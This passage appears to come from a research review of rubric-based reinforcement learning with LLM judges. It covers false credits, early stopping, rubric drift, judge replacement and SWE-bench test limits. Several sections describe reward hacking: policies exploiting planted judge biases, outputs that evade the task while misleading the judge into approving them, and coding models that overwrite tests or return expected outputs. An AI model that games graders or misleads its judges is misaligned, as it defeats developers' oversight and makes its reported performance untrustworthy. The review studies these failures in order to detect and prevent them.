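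The panel makes mistakes too, so some of the "false" credits were probably correct. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, its members scored 79–81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal importance to met and unmet criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A developer who looked only at this test might have considered GPT-4o-mini good enough, although it did much worse as a training judge.

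### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 new credits. GPT-5.4 described why each verdict was wrong, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types. Each could easily occur in code review:

| Type | Share | Criterion | Review that gets undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | Names the injection and its line | "This query is open to SQL injection." |
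| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | Names the missing null check and when it crashes | "I would put the two deleted lines back." |
| Something related counts as the thing itself | 29.4% | Proposes a working fix for the injection | "Serve this page over HTTPS to protect customer data." |

The first review gives no line number. The second doesn't explain what the deleted lines did, but a judge can infer that from the diff in its prompt and credit the review for it. The third recommends encrypting the connection, which is good practice but doesn't stop a visitor from typing an injection into the web address.

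The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were similar for both judges and stayed stable during training. The policy apparently learned to produce more of the same kinds of mistakes instead of new ones.

In the most common subtype, 32.9% of all cases, the criterion had the form "A and B" and the judge gave credit when only one half was met. The judges' instructions already ruled this out, so instructions alone weren't enough. A developer could ask the judge for separate verdicts on the injection and on its line, and have the program award the 3 points only if both are positive. This keeps the criterion equally strict without relying on the judge to enforce the "and".

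### How far a stronger judge helps

A stronger judge was the most effective remedy in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level.

But a stronger judge can also be misled, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found with GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that served as Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge. Their experiment worked as follows:

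1. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 responses to general instructions from 0 to 9.
2. Small Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score directly, and others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS's reasoning.
3. Each judge supplied the reward for training a policy, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. GPT-OSS scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new instructions.

With judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while the scores GPT-OSS gave them rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

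With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, and GPT-OSS's score climbed especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and add text that misled the judge into approving the evasion. One policy did so in all 100 outputs inspected. Rewriting GPT-OSS's instructions to target the pattern didn't help. The outputs also scored well with GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard, a widely used chat benchmark, so the weakness wasn't specific to one model.

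Agreement on a fixed test set gave almost no warning of any of this. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, multiplied by 100:

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, direct score | 87.8 | GPT-OSS scored the policy poorly |
| The same, with a rubric | 89.7 | GPT-OSS scored the policy poorly |
| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | GPT-OSS scored the policy poorly |
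| 8 billion, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS | 89.3 | GPT-OSS scored the policy highly, but the outputs misled it |

GPT-OSS wrote the rubrics in the second row. They improved agreement but did not stop the reward hacking. This is discouraging, though the judge still gave one overall score after reading the rubric. The experiment didn't test separate verdicts on specific criteria, which might be harder to exploit.

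These results also limit what a developer can conclude from a reference panel's score. A panel of three models from different companies is harder to mislead than one model, but if its score rises, the developer still has to read some of the outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs ended before step 500, which may have been too early for the policy to find a strategy of this kind, although step counts from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

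### Stopping in time

If quality peaks in the middle of a run, a developer can keep the model from that point. The training judge's score doesn't reveal the peak, because it keeps rising, and a panel of frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have the policy write ten responses to each of 300 test questions.
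2. Calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of those responses with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Remove the rubric and do the same calculation for the same responses.

> gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.6 with the rubric and 0.5 without it, the gap is ln 0.5 − ln 0.6, or about −0.18. The gap moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

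In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. With the weak judge, both stopped improving midway through training.

Choosing a checkpoint by the gap had a modest practical benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen this way scored at most 0.13 points below the best available one on the panel's scale, while the checkpoint chosen by the training judge's score fell 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. Early stopping also keeps any bad behavior the policy learned before the peak.

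The gap probably can't reveal weaknesses in the rubric either, because its standard is a set of responses written to satisfy that rubric. If the rubric encourages padding, those responses will contain padding too.

Early stopping would have prevented a much larger drop in score in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the model on benchmarks not used in training. In the science run, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. The late responses were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all hit the length limit.

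Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each step. All the attempts in a group face the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organised", then earns a reward only on some steps. Average scores from Sonnet over steps 400 to 600 were:

| Training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
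| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the full rubric. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5% would have given a much higher score than either late average. So dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is, or as a supplement to early stopping.

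Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped, the other can still reward the same trick. Dropping similar criteria together worked better. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the attempts in a group, scored 27.0% in medicine, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suspect this weighting concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

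Code review would need an exception, because a review with an invented defect could tie with a perfect one at any step that dropped the penalty for inventing defects. Keeping that penalty at every step seems safer.

### Why the policy finds some errors sooner

Real judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases of their own in an environment called CHERRL. An ordinary judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second judge looks for one chosen feature:

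> training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the feature is present

Because the environment records the two parts separately, the researchers could see when the bonus began to replace real improvement. They defined the onset as the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses.

They tried four features with two datasets, HealthBench and a set of general instructions called VerInstruct. The policy was Qwen3-4B. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings:

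| Planted preference | Dataset | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind closing phrases | HealthBench | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| A fixed three-part structure | VerInstruct | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio of about 0.5, so it was more common in bad responses.

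Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the favoured feature tends to accompany good work. Ordinary training makes the feature more frequent, or at least doesn't suppress it, so the policy has more chances to receive the judge's bonus for it. Applied to code review, this suggests that a policy would quickly find a judge's bias toward the word "vulnerability", because good reviews of insecure code use the word anyway. It might take longer to find a bias toward "this review is thorough and complete".

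The order of the onsets within each dataset fits this explanation, but each dataset has only three onsets. How often the policy initially uses a feature probably matters too. The researchers suspect that the policy failed to exploit the bonus in the other two settings because kind closing phrases are rare in answers to general instructions, and the three-part structure is rare in medical advice.

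A model can find a bias well before it exploits it fully. In most cases, the feature spread rapidly in the 100 steps after onset. The three-part structure spread slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B found it hard to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the structure only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how quickly the structure spread.

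The damage also varied with what the bonus rewarded. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A bonus of 0.5 is very large, so these runs don't show how quickly a policy would exploit the smaller biases of an ordinary judge.

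### Reading the training logs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could use the training logs to find when the exploitation began. The agent has access to the questions, rubrics, responses and overall scores, but not the two parts of the reward. It compares early and late responses, hypothesizes which feature the policy is exploiting, measures how common that feature is, and narrows down the training step at which it began to spread.

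With its better underlying model, the agent detected all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for Claude Code using the same model. A simpler monitor, which examined three examples at each of 16 points in the run, missed three of the six cases, even when it could see the scores. A single response that ends with a kind phrase looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when responses are compared over time.

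This approach is promising, and a developer could use it on code reviews by saving the policy's output throughout training. But all six runs in the main comparison contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also examined completed runs, and it could be harder to detect a problem at step 120 of a run in progress, before the later responses exist.

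### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge greatly reduced false credits, but it didn't ensure that the trained model's answers were better. For the medical run with that judge, the three panel models compared answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

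The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. *Presence criteria*, which reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. *Absence criteria*, which require a response to be free of something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

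During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers made more claims and therefore more false ones, although the proportion of false claims wasn't related to how many presence criteria an answer satisfied. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics to test whether that would fix the problem.

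The comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral either. The judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, which is sensible for medical advice but favours the original model. No doctors took part. Still, the trained model's answers were almost three times as long, so the loss of conciseness is easy to believe.

The strong judge did less harm in science, where the overall rating fell by about 0.3 points. Even so, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

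The shop's rubric is more balanced, because the penalty for an invented defect accounts for 3 of its 12 points (25%). But it has no criterion against trivial remarks, repetition or a condescending tone. A developer could add such criteria, or a length limit like the one in Sphinx.

It is unclear whether negative criteria solve the problem. RubricHub left out penalties because its medical model scored lower on HealthBench with them. But criteria that check for the presence of something carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, so the benchmark may understate the benefit of penalties. Criteria that check for absence are also harder to judge, because the judge has to check every claim in the review.

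A developer can also improve the criteria that separate the best answers from the rest. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking comes mainly from failing to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. Late in training, most of the policy's answers are at least good, so that distinction determines how the policy changes. They write rubrics by comparing strong and varied answers, and report that this substantially reduces reward hacking. It may not help with padding, since comparing strong answers can also suggest more things to include. A developer can also update the rubric as new faults appear, though this has its own difficulties.

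### Does gaming spread to other behaviour?

A policy that learns to exploit one grader might learn a more general behavior, such as cheating whenever it can. Researchers have tested this on coding tasks, mostly with models that learned to cheat on tests rather than to mislead a judge that uses a rubric.

In 2025, Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit its own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The three researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. These models reliably learned to cheat on the coding tasks, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs.

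In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding environments with exploitable tests. The models learned tricks such as overwriting the tests or returning the expected output without solving the problem. They also cheated more on new tasks, including a chess game against a strong program, but mainly when the task resembled their training or had an obvious scoring rule. Often they tried one trick and gave up. Their scores stayed close to zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, apart from one problem that Kimi already had before training.

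The difference may be because Anthropic and the UK researchers first trained their models on documents describing the exploits, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to discover them on their own. The documents may have taught the earlier models to associate cheating with being a bad character in general. Yudelson and Ivanov also concede that their training may have been too short or too weak to produce broader effects.

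*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning to train models on invented conversations in which an assistant games its grading. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the gaming spread to new and more realistic tasks, and that some of the models also became misaligned in other ways. The evidence that gaming spreads to similar tasks is fairly strong, but the evidence that it causes broader misalignment depends heavily on the model and the training method.

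Telling a model not to cheat does little if cheating still earns more reward. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a stern warning partway through training, cheating fell briefly and then recovered. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained copies of GPT-OSS-20B to follow a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained them on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. The copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks. Continuing to reward them for following the rules during the second stage didn't reduce the cheating.

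In the same study, the original GPT-OSS-20B cheated on 38% of a set of programming problems that nobody could solve honestly after the coding training, up from 3% before it. Its cheating rose only slightly on the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, where the prompt reveals a flawed scoring rule. Those tasks are closer to rubric-graded writing, so a habit of cheating on tests may not carry over strongly to written work. But the model already gamed the text tasks often before the training, which left less room for an increase.

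## Rubrics that go out of date during training

Most of the policies that learned to exploit a rubric trained on one that never changed. But a rubric that fits well at step 1 can fit badly by step 1,000, even if the policy hasn't learned any tricks. This loss of fit is called *rubric drift*, and it has three causes:

- The policy changes. It learns to meet some criteria every time, and it develops new faults that no criterion covers.
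- People change their standards as they read more of the policy's work.
- A developer replaces the judge or edits its prompt, and the same work gets different scores.

New criteria can help with a changed policy, but they don't help if the judge's scale has moved.

### Criteria that every review meets

Suppose that late in training, every review of the shop's pull request names the injection, proposes a working fix and invents no defects. The reviews differ only in whether they name the null check (3 points) and state the severity (1 point). The table shows what happens if the developer deletes the injection criterion:

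| Review | Points out of 12 | Points out of 9, without the injection criterion | Advantage either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the null check and states severity | 12 | 9 | +1.26 |
| Doesn't state severity | 11 | 8 | +0.63 |
| Misses the null check | 9 | 6 | −0.63 |
| Does neither | 8 | 5 | −1.26 |

The injection criterion adds 3 points to every review's score and 3 points to the average, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average, and a quarter of the rubric's weight has no effect on the update. A criterion that no review meets cancels in the same way. Once the policy meets all five criteria every time, it learns nothing more from this task.

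Deleting a saturated criterion removes some protection, because the criterion would separate the reviews again if one of them stopped naming the injection.

### People change their standards

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) introduced the term *criteria drift* for a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them decide what their criteria are. The paper presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks people to grade sample outputs, and chooses the grading prompts or programs that best agree with those grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all in advance.

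An engineer at the shop might start with the rubric item "States severity". After reading fifty reviews that call every defect critical, the engineer might decide that a severity label is useless unless it ranks the injection above the null check. Even if the policy hasn't changed, the engineer's earlier grades now reflect an old standard, so testing a judge against them would be misleading until the engineer regrades those reviews.

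Shankar studied evaluation rather than training, so the consequences for a training run are an inference. A sensible precaution would be to read a few dozen outputs before settling on the first rubric and more partway through training.

### New criteria from pairs of responses

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while the policy trains. They start with human-written rubrics and do the following at every step:

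1. Sample eight responses from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Show o3-mini the responses in pairs. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Each new criterion must come from something in one of the two responses.
3. Merge the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
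4. Score the policy's responses against the human criteria and the new ones together.

The method keeps the human criteria throughout and generates the others afresh each time. If the policy began to pad its code reviews, comparing one with a shorter review could produce a criterion against trivial remarks. The experiment included some criteria of this kind, such as "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

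The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on general prompts and on expert science and mathematics questions:

| Training | General test rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Expert test rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6 |
| Human rubrics only | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 40.9 |
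| Plus criteria from pairs, original model | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% | 41.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous step | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5 |

The largest gain is in AlpacaEval wins, from 46.4% to 55.0%, but it shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for length. The gains of about 2 points on the test rubrics are more convincing, because those rubrics contain only human criteria that the method never changed. Pairs were barely better than single responses on these rubrics.

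Rezaei and colleagues also argue theoretically that if true quality is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the unlisted ones. Adding criteria therefore lowers the limit on the error, but only if they are part of true quality. If o3-mini adds a criterion that rewards a habit that doesn't improve quality, that criterion introduces its own error.

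### Criteria that evolve with the policy

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Their method keeps a changing pool of criteria for each question:

1. Before training, search the web for the question and have GPT-4.1 write initial criteria from the results. These stay for the whole run.
2. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts and adds criteria for useful new information and for bad habits. One bad habit was copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.
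3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the rollouts. A program removes any added criterion on which all the rollouts score the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the largest spread.

Training with this method raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but most of that gain didn't depend on changing the criteria. In a comparison on three of the benchmarks, evolving the criteria raised scores by up to 2 points over using the initial ones alone, and the gap widened as training continued.

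Giving the rubric writer search results when it wrote the initial criteria also helped. In shorter runs with fixed criteria, the average was 56.7 with search results and 55.6 without them. A rubric writer for code review could similarly be given the repository or the eventual fix.

Keeping the criteria with the largest spread can mean keeping vague ones, because a criterion that the judge applies almost at random also has a large spread. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to writing video scripts, where it scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for a fixed rubric. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so the result only suggests that changing criteria can do harm.

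### Replacing only the saturated criteria

Tian and colleagues replace a criterion only if all eight rollouts get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 compares the rollouts and writes up to three replacements, each worth as many points as the old criterion. The judge then regrades the same rollouts on the new criteria before the policy updates. Criteria that every rollout fails stay in the rubric, since they may describe something the policy hasn't learned yet.

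In one group, all eight scripts included every element the user asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events, and the scores spread out.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three types of video script, with four runs per method:

| Rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.7 |
| Fixed | 72.0 |
| New criteria reward a good quality | 74.0 |
| New criteria reward the absence of a flaw | 75.8 |

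Criteria about flaws worked here, but in RubricHub, penalties lowered the trained model's score. The wording may explain part of the difference, because here a high mark always meant a better script, so the judge had no negative points to misinterpret.

GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also graded the final scripts, but independent blind comparisons by five computer science PhD students supported the result. In 60 comparisons, the majority preferred the script from the changing rubric 38 times and the one from the fixed rubric 13 times. The method needed only 7.8% more model calls than the fixed rubric. On a general writing benchmark, the score rose only from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

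A separate experiment better isolates the effect of revising the rubric. Tian and colleagues copied a partly trained model and continued training one copy with the old rubric and the other with a revised one, keeping everything else, including the data order, the same. The copy trained with the revised rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20, averaged over three such pairs.

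They also checked whether the policy forgot the criteria they had removed. At the end of training, 90.4% of new scripts got full marks on those criteria, up from 86.6% halfway through. All scripts in the original groups had gotten full marks, but some groups probably did so by luck, so there is little sign of forgetting. A developer should still probably never retire the injection criterion, because even a small relapse would matter.

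The number of rollouts also matters. When the researchers looked at only four of the eight, 13.2% of the groups that seemed saturated weren't.

### Telling excellent work from very good work

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues refine the rubric before training. Their case for concentrating on the best answers starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal trained model writes each response with this probability:

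> new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the tenth of responses with the highest rewards makes up 15% of what the trained model writes. With β = 0.1, it makes up 63%, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%. Mistakes in ranking poor responses then hardly matter, while mistakes at the top largely determine the result. (A bad response that the judge scores highly counts as a mistake at the top, so false credit still matters.)

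To make the rubric better at distinguishing between the best responses, the researchers collect responses from strong models, score them, and have GPT-4.1 write criteria that separate the top two. They then repeat the process with the improved rubric. Two excellent reviews of the shop's pull request might both earn 12 points, even though only one notices that the function crashes for logged-out visitors before it builds the query, so an attacker needs an account.

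They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each rubric and compared it with the finished version of Qwen3-8B:

| Rubric | Wins, medicine | Wins, finance |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 49.6% |

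GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, which favours the method, but the HealthBench score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

The refined rubrics were still weak at comparing two good responses, where accuracy matters most according to the theory. The final rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of these pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong. The version with four pairs from a single strong model agreed slightly more often (49.2%) but led to a worse policy, so this measure doesn't fully predict the outcome of training.

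### A critic that looks for the likeliest fault

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, drop the fixed list of criteria. A second model, the critic, finds one likely fault in each output:

1. The policy writes several programs for a problem.
2. The critic reads each program and proposes a test that it will probably fail.
3. An outside validator checks the test. If the test is valid and the program fails it, the critic earns 1 and the program 0. Otherwise the program earns 1 and the critic 0.
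4. Both models train on the results with DPO, so the critic keeps looking for faults that the policy still has.

This is one of the few methods with results on code. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, using 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs. Ordinary training with the dataset's tests reached 55.9, using about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs.

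Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the critic fixed. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy's HumanEval score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these gains amount to one and three more problems solved. The falling detection rate is stronger evidence than this small difference that a fixed critic goes out of date.

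The method depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in a biography-writing experiment, factual accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model. This dependence limits the method for work that no test can grade. If a critic claims that a review's proposed fix still allows the injection, a program can apply the fix and try the attack. But checking a claim that the review is condescending would require another model as judge, which would be prone to the usual errors.

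### Letting the policy write its own rubric

A model that writes its own criteria could write easy ones. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) guards against this by rewarding the model only for criteria that separate the rollouts and correlate with correct final answers. This method works for questions with known answers. For code review, a developer could plant bugs and check whether reviews that meet the new criteria find more of them.

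*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works without such answers. It uses one Qwen3-8B model as both policy and rubric writer, with a small frozen judge. When the two roles alternated on a fixed schedule, every response got the same reward in 27–32% of groups up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000. *EvoRubrics* (2026) instead updates the rubric writer at every step.

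RACE uses the rewards to decide when to switch from training the policy to training the rubric writer. If a group of responses gets nearly equal scores and the responses are alike, RACE ignores the group. If the scores are nearly equal but the responses vary, it attributes the close scores to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. When high, equal scores become common, it trains the rubric writer on the saved pairs, rewarding rubrics that widen the score gap within each pair. The resulting policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for a fixed schedule and 71.0 for fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1.

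Rewarding a wide gap between scores doesn't directly encourage the model to write easy criteria, but the system ranks each pair with the old rubric, which had just failed to separate the group. If all the scores were equal, the system picks the "better" response by an arbitrary rule, and the model can be rewarded for a new rubric that scores the worse response higher.

The share of criteria that were just short labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, which suggests the rubrics became more specific. But in about a quarter of the groups, every response still received the same reward, mostly because all of them scored highly. Either a better policy or an easier rubric would produce that pattern.

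### Comparing scores after the rubric changes

Suppose every review earns 12 out of 12, and the developer replaces the injection criterion with a harder one that half the reviews meet. The average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.875, although the reviews are the same. GRPO can still work if the judge grades the whole group with the same version of the rubric, but the training curve no longer shows whether the policy is improving. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest reward may just be picking the one graded with the easiest rubric.

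*Versioning* means storing the exact rubric, judge and judge prompt with every reward, so that a developer can tell a change in the policy from a change in the grading. It takes little work, but none of these experiments measured its benefit separately.

Researchers have more often used frozen, held-out rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues used human test rubrics that never received new criteria, and Tian and colleagues graded every script on the same twelve measures. Keeping the rubric fixed makes checkpoints comparable and shows whether success on the new criteria carries over to the old standard. But frozen rubrics can also saturate, and they have gaps of their own, so it's also worth having people compare outputs without a rubric.

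### Replacing the judge

A new judge can change the scores even if the policy and rubric stay the same. Suppose the old judge gives four reviews 6, 7, 7 and 9 out of 10:

| Replacement judge | New scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 6, 7, 7, 9 | −1.15, −0.23, −0.23, +1.61 |
| Stricter by one point | 5, 6, 6, 8 | −1.15, −0.23, −0.23, +1.61 |
| Can't separate them | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
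| Prefers the opposite order | 9, 7, 7, 6 | +1.61, −0.23, −0.23, −1.15 |

The stricter judge changes the average but has no effect on training. The judge with the opposite preference trains the policy in the wrong direction but leaves the average at 7.25, so a developer who monitors only the average would miss the problem.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) separates these three effects by having successive versions of a judge score the same proposals, which contain known defects. After an update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores were the same value. A constant correction can't restore the differences lost in those scores. A newer or larger judge isn't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases. It found only one robust gain between adjacent sizes or releases,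 from the Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters to the one with 4 billion.

The usual remedy is to regrade a fixed set of old outputs with the new judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this on essays. An upgrade within one model family had changed scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts in the study. The paper also found that 30–100 human-graded essays were enough to correct most of the error that recalibration could remove.

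That test didn't involve reinforcement learning or code. For a code-review run, the old outputs should include whole groups of reviews of the same pull request, from early and late in training, so the developer can compare how the reviews rank within each group as well as the average score. Keeping one judge for the entire run is safer still. That may require a model whose weights the developer can store, because the provider of one judge in the essay study restricted access to it before the study finished.

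## Rubric scores compared with running the code

Unless a test is flaky, a repair that passes it at step 1 of training will still pass at step 1,000, even if the developer has changed judges by then. This consistency makes tests a useful check on rubrics, and many software tasks have both. But tests can also give wrong results, and a developer needs to know what kinds of errors to expect before treating those results as ground truth.

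Most of the comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some of the tests check the fix, and others check that existing features still work. A patch resolves the issue if it passes all of them.

### What tests accept wrongly

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Across five models, the pass rate was on average 24 percentage points higher than the share of patches the maintainers would merge, after adjusting for their rejection of about a third of the human-written patches. Without that adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

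Taste may account for some of the gap between the maintainers' decisions and the test results, but small objections don't fully explain it. The maintainers rejected many human patches but rated them on average as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so small objections often decided the outcome. METR therefore tried a looser standard, counting any patch that passed the tests and that a maintainer rated above 80%. Under that standard, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests alone.

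Test scores and maintainers' opinions also improved at different times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also wrote more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

The human patches in the study changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results are weak evidence about large changes. An earlier METR comparison used harder tasks, with human patches of more than 500 lines, but it covered 18 tasks and one model, and its reviewers were METR's own staff.

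### What tests reject wrongly

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looks at the opposite mistake. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation. One task asks pylint's diagram tool to read Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately.
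- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had requested. One SymPy task describes a missing root in a modular equation, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three separate issues.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to problems a strong model struggled with, and the audit did not examine the other 362. The percentages amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

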